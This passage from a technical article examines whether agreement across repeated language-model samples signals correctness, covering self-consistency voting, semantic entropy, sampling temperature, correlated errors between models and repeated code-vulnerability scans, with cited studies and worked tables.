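Llama's accuracy was barely above the 25% expected from guessing, so its column may show only that a model can be consistent about a subject it knows almost nothing about. Qwen's column is harder to dismiss, although its figure in the bottom row is based on only 59 questions. Bahuguna also tried accepting the most common answer from eight samples if at least six agreed on it, and otherwise drawing all 64. This used fewer samples but didn't improve accuracy.

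Giving more weight to samples in which the model seems more confident does not appear to improve the vote. Bahuguna found that when a Qwen sample disagreed with the consensus, the model typically still gave that sample's answer letter odds of more than 700 million to one over the next option. The reasoning apparently settles the answer before the model writes the letter, so the letter's probability doesn't distinguish between disagreeing samples. Althoubi tested seven weighted or learned voting methods on eight models and five tests, 280 combinations in all, and none was significantly better than a plain vote.

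These are weak models by current standards, but stronger ones also repeat their mistakes. Bahuguna cites a 2026 study by another Zhang and colleagues, in which GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered financial questions that the researchers had reworded without changing the meaning. The models were right about nine times in ten. Of their errors, 60% occurred where at least 80% of the answers agreed.

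### How much of a wrong consensus chance explains

Samples can agree on a wrong answer without any hidden link between them. If a model has a 90% chance of giving that answer each time, about 45 of 50 independent samples will give it. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the agreement this explains.

They used several batches of samples per question and kept the batches whose most common answer was wrong. Then they simulated independent samples in two ways. One simulation spread the wrong votes evenly over the wrong answers. The other spread them in the proportions seen in the other batches on the same question, so that no batch was used to predict itself.

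Their index converts back into shares of the vote. When a batch from GPT-4.1 on GPQA Diamond was wrong, an average of 87% of its samples gave the winning answer. If the samples were spread evenly, that share would be a little under 40%. If they were drawn independently from a fixed set of favourite answers for each question, it would be about 79%. For Qwen3.5-122B, the observed share and the share simulated with favourites were both 67%. Across five open-weights models and two tests, independent draws from fixed favourites reproduced essentially all of the agreement in all ten cases.

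For the GPT-4.1 family, the same simulation accounted for 81–93% of the agreement on GPQA Diamond, but only 59–78% on AIME, where answers are whole numbers instead of four options. The rest may come from how the data were collected. The GPT-4.1 samples come from an audit in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), for which 53 graduate students each wrote their own prompts. The most common wrong answer to a question may change with the prompt. When Zhang and colleagues let that answer vary between batches, the simulation produced more than enough agreement to account for the rest on AIME. They can't separate the effect of the model family from that of the collection method.

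The open-weights result fits the earlier assumption that samples are independent once the answer probabilities for each question are fixed. Under that assumption, extra samples only show more precisely which answer the model is most likely to give, and the decomposition doesn't explain why.

### Whether 80% agreement means 80% right

If recurrence is to serve as a measure of confidence, answers that 80% of samples agree on should be right about 80% of the time. A measure with this property at every level is *calibrated*. The usual summary of how far it falls short is *expected calibration error*. We sort the questions into groups by agreement, take the gap between average agreement and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the group's share of the questions. Here is an invented example with 100 questions:

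| Questions | Average agreement | Right | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90% | 70% | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 30 | 60% | 60% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 20 | 40% | 50% | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The expected calibration error is 0.12, which doesn't show the direction of each gap. This model is overconfident where its samples agree and underconfident where they don't. A measure can rank answers well and still be badly calibrated. If answers with 90% agreement were right 60% of the time and all others were right 10% of the time, agreement would be very useful for sorting answers, but 90% agreement wouldn't mean a 90% chance of being right.

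Ding's audit tested both properties. The students drew 50 samples per question from three sizes of GPT-4.1 on GPQA Diamond and AIME, 265,000 samples in total. Ding then calculated the rank correlation between agreement and whether the most common answer was right, for twelve combinations of model, prompt and test. All twelve were positive, from 0.20 to 0.59. These correlations are weak, but slightly less so than they look, because each answer is either right or wrong and so even a perfect ranking usually can't reach 1. With half the answers right and no ties in agreement, the maximum is about 0.87.

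The error rates at high agreement are easier to interpret. The table gives some of Ding's results on GPQA Diamond, including a smaller check on Anthropic's Claude models. The likelihood ratio of high agreement follows from the two columns before it.

| Model | Right overall | Right when at least 80% of samples agree | Likelihood ratio | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 40% | 50% | 1.5 | 0.36 |
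| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 64% | 1.6 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, chain-of-thought prompt | 58% | 72% | 1.9 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 52% | 1.2 | 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63% | 80% | 2.3 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58% | 64% | 1.3 | 0.35 |

For GPT-4.1, high agreement was almost useless as evidence that an answer was right. At least 80% of its samples agreed in 77% of cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong. The largest model in each family was the most consistent but not the most accurate. Ding repeated the GPT-4.1 comparison on 48 questions with a fixed prompt and a recorded model version, and the larger model was again more consistent than the mini version, with the same accuracy. The Claude figures are rough because they come from only ten samples for each of 48 questions.

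Many of the confident errors recur on the same questions. On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every student who tried it. Some of these errors may be faults in the answer key, since Ding found a few questions that looked ambiguous or mislabelled. Part of the agreement also came from the position of the options. When Ding shuffled them, the majority accuracy of GPT-4.1 mini dropped from 50% to 29%, although the uncertainty is large with only 48 questions.

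Models from different companies shared some errors. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 of 46 questions, and on ten of those they chose the same wrong option, about twice as many as their preferences for certain answer letters would predict. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 chose the same wrong option on six of the twelve questions they both got wrong, which could be chance. Agreement between models from different companies is therefore also weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent.

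Agreement did much better in Althoubi's experiments. One common measure of a ranking is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has more agreement behind it than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. For the Qwen3 models on MATH-500 it was between 0.92 and 0.96, and on the other four tests combined between 0.81 and 0.89. On GPQA Diamond alone, it ranged from 0.61 to 0.80 across eight models. Lucky guesses explain some of that drop, because a model's output can't be used to distinguish a lucky guess from a wrong one. Althoubi estimates that more than half of the right answers from Google's Gemma 3 12B on this test were guesses, which would limit any measure based on its output to a score of at most 0.74.

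In these experiments, agreement is a good guide to truth when a model answers open-ended maths questions that it mostly gets right, but a poor one on difficult multiple-choice questions with tempting wrong options. Even where it is a poor guide, it can reduce the number of samples needed. In a simulation on Ding's data, stopping as soon as a consensus formed used 60% fewer samples with no increase in errors.

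### Comparing answers in free text

Exam answers are convenient because software can tell at once whether two of them match. With free text, "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" have to count as one answer, which is a simpler version of the matching problem for code findings. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed a measure called *semantic entropy* that deals with this in three steps:

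1. Draw several answers to the same question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each one implies the other.
3. Add up the probability in each group and calculate the entropy of the groups.

A separate language model makes the judgements in step 2. It checks that each answer implies the other, because "Paris, in northern France" implies "Paris" but "Paris" doesn't imply "in northern France". *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared such groupings with a human rater's and found roughly 80–90% agreement, so some matching errors remain even with short answers.

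Entropy measures how spread out the answers are across the groups, and high entropy warns that an answer may be unreliable. It is the sum of −*p* log *p* over all groups, where *p* is the probability of a group. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. The right answer is the mutant protein KRAS G12C, but a model sometimes answered G12D. If six of ten samples are G12C and four are G12D, the entropy is 0.67 with natural logarithms. If all ten agree, it is zero, and if they divide evenly among five answers, it is 1.61.

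*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) applied the same idea to longer passages. After a model writes a passage, the method has it write several more from the same prompt and checks each sentence of the original against them. Sentences that the new passages don't support get a worse score. According to the 2024 survey *Hallucination Detection and Hallucination Mitigation*, the comparison can use overlapping words, similarity of meaning, automatically generated questions, a model that detects contradictions, or a direct question to a language model. The direct question worked best and needed the most computation. Manakul and colleagues tested the method on 238 passages by GPT-3, mostly about people. It used no outside source of facts and outperformed the alternatives they tried.

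A multi-sentence passage resembles a code review more than an exam answer does, and it can omit true facts that other samples include. If one sampled biography mentions a prize that the others leave out, a test for contradictions won't flag the sentence, but a test for support in the other samples will count the omission against it. This happens even if the prize is real and the other samples covered something else.

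Neither method can detect a mistake that the model makes every time. Farquhar and colleagues explicitly limit their work to *confabulations*, their term for claims that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They exclude answers that are consistently wrong because the model learned a common misconception or makes systematic reasoning errors.

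Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied those excluded errors. According to Althoubi's summary, they drew 15 samples per question and looked for cases where every sample had the same meaning as the model's default answer and all were wrong. Semantic entropy ranked a right answer as more reliable than a wrong one 88% of the time when the errors were inconsistent, but only 46% of the time when they were consistent, which is slightly worse than chance. This is to be expected, because a unanimous error has an entropy of zero, while some right answers come with a little disagreement and therefore look less reliable. Consistent errors did not become less common in larger models, and all four kinds of detector tested performed poorly on them. Adding information from a second model improved detection.

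### How training affects calibration

For some models, sampling frequencies closely match the truth. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) ran more than 650 evaluations on trivia, factual questions and maths, using models of many sizes. They drew 50 samples per question, grouped them by meaning, and compared the share of the largest group with its accuracy. *Base models*, which have only learned to predict text, were well calibrated nearly every time when they answered directly, even the smallest ones.

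The proposed explanation starts from the penalty that training imposes for assigning low probability to the text that actually follows. Suppose that, across a large set of questions, a model puts 70% of its probability on its most likely answer but is right on only 60% of them. Shifting some probability away from that answer would reduce the penalty, so training should already have made that change. The model can make this adjustment only if it can predict, before it starts writing, how its answers are likely to be distributed.

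The argument fails in two situations, and measured calibration usually changed in both. The first is chain-of-thought, because a model that needs to work through a problem can't predict its final answer beforehand. On GSM8K, this made base models underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, although many samples disagreed with it. The second is training that rewards preferred or successful answers instead of penalising poor predictions. Many models trained this way were overconfident. In one family built on Mistral 7B, calibration remained fairly good after training on example conversations, then became much worse after training on preferences between answers.

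The direction of the error also depends on the task. Models that combined this later training with chain-of-thought were underconfident on grade-school maths and overconfident on competition problems. For such a model, an agreement threshold set on one task may not mean the same on another. Commercial models generally use both, so the theory gives no reason to expect that a claim they make in 80% of runs has an 80% chance of being true.

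Developers might restore the connection between agreement and correctness by training for it. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) describes a method that draws a group of answers and gives the model two rewards, one for being correct and one for agreement that tracks correctness. The method requires questions with known answers. An equivalent for code review would need a large set of already checked findings, both true and false.

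### From answers to lists of findings

Wang and colleagues pointed out that self-consistency applies only when the answer comes from a fixed set. They thought it could extend to open text, given a good way to tell whether two outputs agree or contradict each other. That would not be enough for a code review, because a report about the login page neither supports nor contradicts one about the download page. In an exam, each sample gives one answer to the same question, so a vote for 25 miles also counts against 40 miles. A right answer that appears in 30% of samples can win that vote if the wrong answers are scattered. But a true finding that appears in 30% of code review runs will usually fail a filter that requires three runs out of five, however rare the false findings are.

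A finding's recurrence rate also falls when some runs never open the relevant file. If an agent opens a certain file in 30% of its runs and recognises the flaw there in 90% of those, the finding appears in 27% of runs (0.3 × 0.9) and has about a 13% chance of appearing in at least three of five. If a tool instead showed the model that file five times and asked about the flaw, the chance of at least three correct verdicts would be 99%. The model's judgement is the same in both cases, so the low recurrence rate mostly reflects how seldom the agent opened the file.

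Asking about one suspected flaw at a time turns the review back into a question with a fixed set of answers, so results about self-consistency apply more directly. But self-consistency worked partly because mistaken samples were spread across different answers, and when the only possible answers are "flaw" and "no flaw", every mistaken sample gives the same one. The right answer then needs a majority, as in Condorcet's theorem. With an open list, a model can invent many different false findings, and a filter that keeps only repeated findings will remove those that vary from run to run. The exam results give good reason to expect that other false findings will recur, perhaps in different models too, but they don't show what proportion of false findings in real code will do so.

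## Experiments that change temperature, input order or model

A recurrence rate depends on how much the runs could differ. Runs of one model with the same prompt differ mainly because the model chooses tokens randomly, and the temperature setting controls this randomness. A user can also reorder the input, reword the prompt or switch to another model, and each change can expose errors that repeating the same prompt does not.

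### How temperature changes recurrence

Before a model writes a token, it gives every possible token *k* a score, *l*ₖ. The software turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula, which Renze and Guven (2024), in *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, write in this form for a temperature *T*:

P(*k*) = exp(*l*ₖ/*T*) / Σᵢ exp(*l*ᵢ/*T*)

A small *T* magnifies the differences between scores, and a large *T* shrinks them. Suppose a model is about to write its verdict on a line of code, and only three tokens are possible:

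| Next token | Score | Probability at *T* = 1 | Probability at *T* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "vulnerable" | 2 | 66.5% | 99.3% |
| "safe" | 1 | 24.5% | 0.7% |
| "unclear" | 0 | 9.0% | under 0.01% |

Five runs all write "vulnerable" 13% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 97% of the time at 0.2. The scores are the same in both cases, so the extra agreement comes entirely from the lower temperature.

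Suppose a model gives yes-or-no verdicts on two suspected flaws, one real and one false. It leans towards "flaw" on both, by 2 points for the real one and 0.5 for the false one.

| Temperature | Runs that report the real flaw | Runs that report the false flaw | Likelihood ratio for five reports in five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | nearly 100% | 99.3% | 1.03 |
| 1 | 88% | 62% | 5.7 |
| 10 | 55% | 51% | 1.4 |

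At temperatures near zero, both findings recur almost every time. At very high temperatures, the probability of each verdict approaches 50%, and in a longer report both findings would become rare among thousands of unlikely wordings and claims. Repetition separates the two findings best at temperatures in between. If the model had leaned towards "no flaw" on the false claim, a low temperature would have separated them perfectly, but a single run would have been enough, because further runs near zero add almost nothing to the evidence from the first.

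A recurrence rate therefore means little unless the temperature is known. Even the default temperature varies between models. Renze and Guven note that OpenAI set it to 0.7 for GPT-3.5 and 1.0 for GPT-4, without explaining either choice.

### Why outputs differ at temperature zero

Identical requests can produce different text even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the token with the highest score. For an experiment in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Thinking Machines sent a large Qwen3 model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at this setting and got 80 different answers. The first 102 tokens were the same in all 1,000 runs. The model then gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" in 992 runs and as "New York City" in eight.

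The differences start with rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of a sum can affect the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Thinking Machines argues that the calculations that produce a model's output don't normally depend on which core of a graphics processor finishes first. It therefore rejects the common explanation that the differences arise because the cores finish in an unpredictable order.

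The answers differ mainly because traffic from other users changes. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. The software splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes, which changes the rounding. When Thinking Machines rewrote the relevant routines to add numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the fastest version of this fix took 42 seconds to do work that normally took 26.

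These rounding differences are tiny, so they probably change a token only when the top two scores are almost equal. Getting the same finding in ten runs at temperature zero is a very weak test of whether it is true. With the fix, the runs are identical, so a thousand of them provide no more evidence than one.

For agents, Noumi and colleagues consider lowering the temperature less effective than taking decisions away from the model. Their bound on the chance that two runs match doesn't establish this by itself. In the earlier case of 200 decisions, halving either the number of decisions or the chance that each one differs raises the bound from 13% to 37%. Taking decisions away has a practical advantage, though, because ordinary code can make a decision repeat every time, which temperature zero on an ordinary server can't do.

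### Temperature, accuracy and voting

A low temperature makes answers more consistent but has little effect on their accuracy. Renze and Guven gave nine models a 100-question exam at temperatures from 0 to 1, with ten attempts at each question, and found no significant change in any model's accuracy. GPT-3.5 also showed no significant change on a 1,000-question exam. Above a temperature of 1, its accuracy fell, and by 1.6 its text was incoherent.

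GPT-3.5's average score was similar at each temperature, but its results on individual questions changed. At zero it tended to get a question right every time or wrong every time, while from 0.1 upwards its results on each question were more mixed. Because of this, its results at zero differed significantly from those at other settings on two of the ten subjects. Temperature changed how often answers recurred without making the model more reliable.

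Later studies of other tasks found similar results. *LLM4Trust* (2026), which had models assess trustworthiness, ran each task five times and found more consistent outputs at lower temperatures but no clear link to accuracy. Honarvar, Rei and Donaldson collected 1.32 million programs from 22 models for *The “Question Neighbourhood” Approach for Systematic Evaluation of Code-Generating LLMs*. Setting the temperature to zero made some models more consistent at solving the same problem correctly, but rarely changed overall accuracy meaningfully.

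A model can give consistent answers even when it cannot tell vulnerable code from safe code at all. *SV-TrustEval-C* (2025) tested eleven models at temperature zero on C code from a standard test suite, in which each file has a vulnerable function and a safe one. Three small models, two versions of CodeLlama and one of CodeQwen, labelled every vulnerable function as vulnerable and no safe function as safe. Repeated runs would have produced almost identical findings without showing which functions were vulnerable. These models are old, but a voting filter would have the same problem with any model that flags everything.

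Voting requires some randomness. Du, Yang and Welleck (2025), in *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference*, compared temperatures for 13 models on each of two tasks. They took a majority vote on competition maths, and counted a programming problem as solved if any of the generated programs passed the tests. The table shows the average accuracy lost, in percentage points, compared with each model's best temperature at 128 samples.

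| Temperature | Majority vote on maths | Any program that passes the tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.6 | 22.5 |
| 0.3 | 3.5 | 10.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 5.1 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| 1.1 | 7.2 | 4.2 |

The best temperature is higher when tests select the answer than when votes do, because a test can identify a right answer that appears only once, while a vote selects it only if it is more common than any wrong answer. A scanner that verifies each finding can therefore probably tolerate more variation between runs than one that counts votes.

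The best temperature also depends on the model and the number of samples. Du and colleagues suggest 0.5 to 0.7 for general models and 0.9 to 1.1 for models trained specifically for the task. For the model they show in detail, lower temperatures worked better with few samples and higher temperatures with many. But small votes can also benefit from a higher temperature. In *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response* (2026), raising the temperature from 0 to 1 on 500 maths questions made single answers less accurate but improved votes among three or five answers.

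Making the majority answer more accurate doesn't necessarily make the level of agreement a better guide to which answers are true. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) tested methods that detect false answers partly from disagreement between samples, at temperatures from 0.3 to 1.2. At higher temperatures, fewer questions got answers that all meant the same thing, but some of the added variation was unrelated to errors, and the methods didn't consistently become better at separating true answers from false ones.

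*Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025) compared programs by running them and found a clearer benefit from raising the temperature. At higher temperatures, disagreement between programs written for the same task revealed more errors. If a task has one correct output and two programs give different outputs, at least one of them must be wrong. If only one of two reviews reports a finding, at least one review is also mistaken or incomplete, but the disagreement doesn't show whether the finding is false or the other review missed it.

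Users can follow any of this advice only if they can set the temperature. Renze and Guven restricted their study to models whose programming interface allowed it. When a provider fixes the temperature, users have to vary the prompt, the input or the model instead.

### Sampling widely and then criticising

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Model-Powered Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection*, used random sampling to find more bugs and a separate step to remove false ones. Smart contracts are programs on a blockchain that often control cryptocurrency. In their system, GPTLens, one or two copies of GPT-4 act as auditors at a temperature of 0.7, and each lists up to three vulnerabilities with its reasons. Another copy, the critic, runs at temperature zero and scores every finding for correctness, severity and profit to an attacker. The system outputs the highest-scoring one.

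The experiment used 13 contracts, each with a publicly recorded vulnerability, and three trials per contract. A trial succeeded only if the output matched the recorded vulnerability, its location and the reason for it.

| Auditors | Selection of the output | Successful trials out of 39 |
|---|---|---|
| One, with one finding | none needed | 13 |
| One, with up to three findings | random | 7 |
| One, with up to three findings | critic | 18 |
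| One, with up to three findings | perfect, using the known answer | 25 |
| Two, with up to three findings each | critic | 23 |
| Two, with up to three findings each | perfect, using the known answer | 29 |

Asking for more findings helped only when the method of selecting among them was better than chance. The critic examined the reasons for a finding and ignored how often it recurred. For instance, when an auditor warned that a function called outside code before updating its records, the critic pointed out that the supposed call only wrote a log entry.

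The critic also made mistakes. On one contract, a single auditor limited to one finding succeeded in two of three trials. With two auditors and the critic, every trial failed, although the auditors had listed the right vulnerability in two of them. In three other contracts, no configuration found the recorded vulnerability.

With only 13 contracts the numbers are rough, and they don't show the effect of temperature because every auditor ran at 0.7. For that, Hu and colleagues cite OpenAI's earlier results for its Codex model. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 0.8 added 13 percentage points to the chance that at least one of 100 attempts at a programming problem was correct. Tests identified the correct attempt, as in the programming experiment by Du and colleagues, whereas GPTLens had to rely on the same model's judgement.

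### Rewording the prompt and reordering the input

A prompt's wording can affect recurrence more than temperature does. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Based Code Clone Detection* (2025) repeatedly asked models whether two pieces of code were copies or near-copies. Changing the temperature generally moved the rate of consistent answers by less than 0.08. Changing the prompt moved it by more than 0.4 for Llama 3.1 and Mistral. Inconsistent answers had little effect on how well the models detected copies overall, so the prompt with the most repeatable answers wasn't necessarily the most accurate.

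Small changes in a prompt's wording can also change a model's answers. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026) had models write ten programs from each original prompt and ten from each slightly altered version, at a temperature of 0.8. For every combination of model and programming language, some alterations significantly changed how many programs were correct or secure, even after correction for multiple comparisons. The experiment only covered writing code, but rewording a reviewer's prompt could have the same effect. Ten runs with one prompt might agree on an error that another wording would avoid.

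Input order can matter for the same reason. In Ding's audit, some of the agreement between samples depended on the position of the answer options. The order of the files a model reads doesn't affect whether the code has a flaw, so if a finding appears only when a certain file comes first, position is at least part of the cause. The code review tool Bugbot has used this idea by shuffling the order of code changes between passes.

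Shuffling the input can also make a scan miss true findings, because a model may overlook a flaw that comes late in a long input. Neither shuffling nor rewording can remove an error that comes from the model's training, and the obvious remedy for such an error is to use a different model.

### Agreement between different models

Different models share many of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on one public set of multiple-choice results and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 42% of the time on the first set and 60% on the second. Random choices among the wrong options would have matched 13% and 33% of the time.

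Models from the same company or with the same basic design had more errors in common, but using models from different developers did not guarantee independent errors. On the larger set, models of average accuracy that shared neither a company nor a design still gave the same wrong answer about 40% of the time. The errors of more accurate models also coincided more often.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) compared 130 models using a measure that adjusts for accuracy. They found the same trend, with similarity to other developers' models rising with accuracy. The measure's basic form is (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement). If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the expected agreement is 82%, the share of questions on which both are right or both are wrong.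 If they actually match on 91%, the score is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. The version they used also counts two different wrong answers as disagreement and takes the models' probabilities into account.

The researchers also had nine models mark other models' answers without an answer key. Each gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, even after adjustment for accuracy. A model that checks another model's findings may therefore approve mistakes that both tend to make.

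*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some of the models' correlation presumably comes from events nobody could have predicted, so it may overstate how similar their reasoning is.

None of this shows that another model is no better than another run. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, made that comparison directly. Errors had a correlation of 0.80 between samples from one model, but only 0.42 between six different models of similar accuracy. A formula in Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, shows what this difference is worth. If two models have error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and their errors have correlation *ρ*, both are wrong with probability

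*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Suppose each answer to a yes-or-no question has a 20% chance of being wrong. With Chen's correlations, the results are:

| Second answer from | Correlation | Both wrong | Answers agree | Right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the same model | 0.80 | 17% | 94% | 82% |
| a different model | 0.42 | 11% | 81% | 87% |
| a hypothetical independent model | 0 | 4% | 68% | 94% |

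A single answer is right 80% of the time, so agreement within one model adds about two points and agreement between two models adds about seven. Seven points is about half the gain expected if the models' errors were independent. A filter that requires agreement also discards more right answers when the second answer comes from a different model. In Chen's own comparison, a vote among three different models beat a vote among three samples from the best one by a modest 2.7 percentage points on average. On competition maths, the advantage was 2.0 points and not statistically significant.

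Pairing models from different families may barely reduce the share of false statements that both accept. Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs of open-weight models on true and false statements, using a simple classifier to read each verdict from the model's internal activity. Errors were less correlated in pairs from different families than in pairs from the same family (0.26 compared with 0.36). But the share of false statements that both models accepted was only slightly lower, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%, and with another type of classifier it was higher, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. Across individual pairs, the share ranged from 0.5% to 29%. Family matters so little because a partner with less correlated errors doesn't help much if it makes more of them.

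Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to expose some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They give each model a statement and its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. With a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, the method exposed 30% to 78% of the false statements that both models accepted in their text answers. In the remaining cases, at least one model accepted the false statement and rejected the true one, so its answers looked consistent.

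Voting across models of unequal quality can be less accurate than using the best model alone. Chen tried every group of three from a pool of 15 models, and on the harder questions the majority was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the group's best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best one alone. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but when models were wrong they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Simecek and colleagues benefited from mixing models in their vulnerability scans, but they collected findings from several models instead of putting them to a vote.

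Findings pooled from many models can still have gaps, and multiple-choice tests probably understate those gaps because weak models sometimes guess correctly. Chen gave models 79 science questions from GPQA Diamond, both with and without answer options. At least one model got each question right when options were given, but every model got the same ten questions wrong without them. A code review has no answer options either, so some flaws may be missing from every model's report.

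## Repeated scans of code for vulnerabilities

Real code doesn't come with a complete list of its vulnerabilities, so it is hard to measure how often true and false findings recur in the same scans. Some studies track every finding across runs but don't establish which ones are true. Others start from known vulnerabilities, so they measure how often true findings recur but not how often false ones do.

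### Agreement with a conventional scanner

Tal and colleagues designed Snyk VulnBench JS (June 2026) to measure repeatability. Five configurations of Claude models each scanned ten small JavaScript applications five times, for a total of 250 scans. The reference set is the 44 problems that Snyk's own conventional scanner finds in the same applications. That scanner gives identical output every time.

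The table treats each configuration separately, so a problem that all five found counts five times. "Medium", "high" and "max" are settings for how much the model reasons.

| Configuration | Matched the reference set | of these, in all five runs | Other findings | of these, in all five runs | of these, in one run only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, medium | 25 | 25 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Opus 4.6, high | 26 | 25 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
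| Opus 4.7, max | 35 | 26 | 36 | 6 | 17 |
| Sonnet 4.6, medium | 36 | 29 | 60 | 5 | 37 |
| Sonnet 4.6, high | 36 | 29 | 54 | 5 | 25 |
| Total | 158 | 134 | 161 | 22 | 80 |

Overall, 85% of the matched findings appeared in all five runs, compared with 14% of the others. If every matched finding were true and every other finding false, recurrence would be good evidence that a finding is true. A true finding would be about six times as likely as a false one to appear in all five runs, and 134 of the 156 findings that did (86%) would be true. At most 24 of the 104 findings that appeared in only one run would be true.

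But an unmatched finding isn't necessarily false. All 25 runs made the two SQL injection reports described earlier, and both count as unmatched, although one is false and the other is probably true. If each configuration cited the same line in every run, these two claims account for ten of the 22 unmatched findings with perfect recurrence, because each claim is counted once for each of the five configurations.

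The reference set also favours flaws that are easy to recognise. A conventional scanner looks for known patterns, such as user input that reaches a system command, and language models detect these patterns well too. Every configuration found all the command injections, hard-coded passwords and reference SQL injections in every run. The benchmark doesn't cover flaws in business logic, where the code runs as written but lets someone do something they shouldn't be allowed to do. The 85% may therefore be a good estimate for textbook flaws but far too high for other flaws.

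The matching rules also differ between the two groups. A model gets credit for a reference finding if it reports the same type of vulnerability anywhere in the application, but two unmatched findings count as the same only if the type, file and line all agree. Suppose a model reports cross-site scripting (a flaw that lets an attacker run scripts in other users' browsers) at line 30 in one run and line 33 in the next. The two runs agree if the reference set contains a cross-site scripting flaw, but otherwise the reports count as two one-off findings. The loose rule makes matched findings look more stable and the strict rule makes unmatched ones look less stable, which widens the gap between them.

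Tal and colleagues acknowledge that the scorer is lenient, but they don't recalculate the recurrence rates under a common rule. Matching probably doesn't explain the whole difference between 85% and 14%. Many of the unmatched reports are marginal complaints, such as missing resource limits or type checks, which a model may well mention in one run and omit in the next. Still, the benchmark shows that models repeat what a conventional scanner would report, which is a narrower result than showing that they repeat true findings.

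Stable output can also be incomplete. In the largest application, a to-do list with file uploads, Opus 4.6 at high effort got the same score in all five runs. Each time, it missed every path traversal flaw in the reference set (flaws that let an attacker reach files outside the intended folder). Comparing the five reports would not have shown a user that these flaws were missing. The application deletes attachments in several places, and the models tended to report a few representative problems rather than every place where a problem occurred.

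### Ten scans of the Pillow library

The ten scans of Pillow in *The History Is the Detector* avoid the problem of unequal matching rules because each finding is a verdict on one location from a fixed list. The scanner was IBM Research's BUGSTONE-E2E, and OpenAI's small model GPT-5 mini gave the verdicts. Of the 243 locations reported in at least one run, 56 appeared in all ten runs, 55 in exactly one, and 132 in between. An average run reported 134 locations, or 55% of the 243.

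The model gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 93.1% of the 8,115 suspicious spots. On 509 spots, it judged the code buggy in some runs and harmless in others. The scanner sends the model small batches of spots that fall under the same rule in the same file, and these 509 spots lay in only 153 of the 1,345 batches. Changes in verdict had a correlation of 0.71 within a batch and practically zero across batches.

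For example, suppose a file copies image data in six places, and a check earlier in the file limits the size of the data. The model will clear all six copies if it takes the check into account, and report all six if it overlooks the check or treats it as inadequate. A single decision can therefore add six one-off findings to a run. Somebody who sorts these findings by hand could save a lot of work by checking one from each batch first. The lack of correlation across batches also means that the differences don't come from some runs being generally stricter than others.

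Clustering also affects the Chao2 estimate of about 302 reportable locations, of which the ten runs had found 80%. The formula treats each one-off finding as a separate observation. If the 55 one-off findings came from far fewer decisions, the estimate is less certain than it looks.

*The History Is the Detector* also reports a way to predict recurrence from a single run. The model sometimes gives more than one verdict on the same location, presumably because several rules match the same line. Of the findings with at least two "buggy" verdicts in a run, 73.0% were unanimous across the ten runs, compared with 15.8% of those with only one. Each run costs about $161, so this method could save a user the cost of several repetitions. But it only predicts that a finding will recur, so it is no better as evidence of truth than recurrence itself.

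The scans stopped before the stage where BUGSTONE-E2E tries to trigger each flaw in a running program. The researchers therefore warn that the extra findings from repeated runs "should not be interpreted as confirmed vulnerabilities". The same caution applies to the 56 findings that every run reported.

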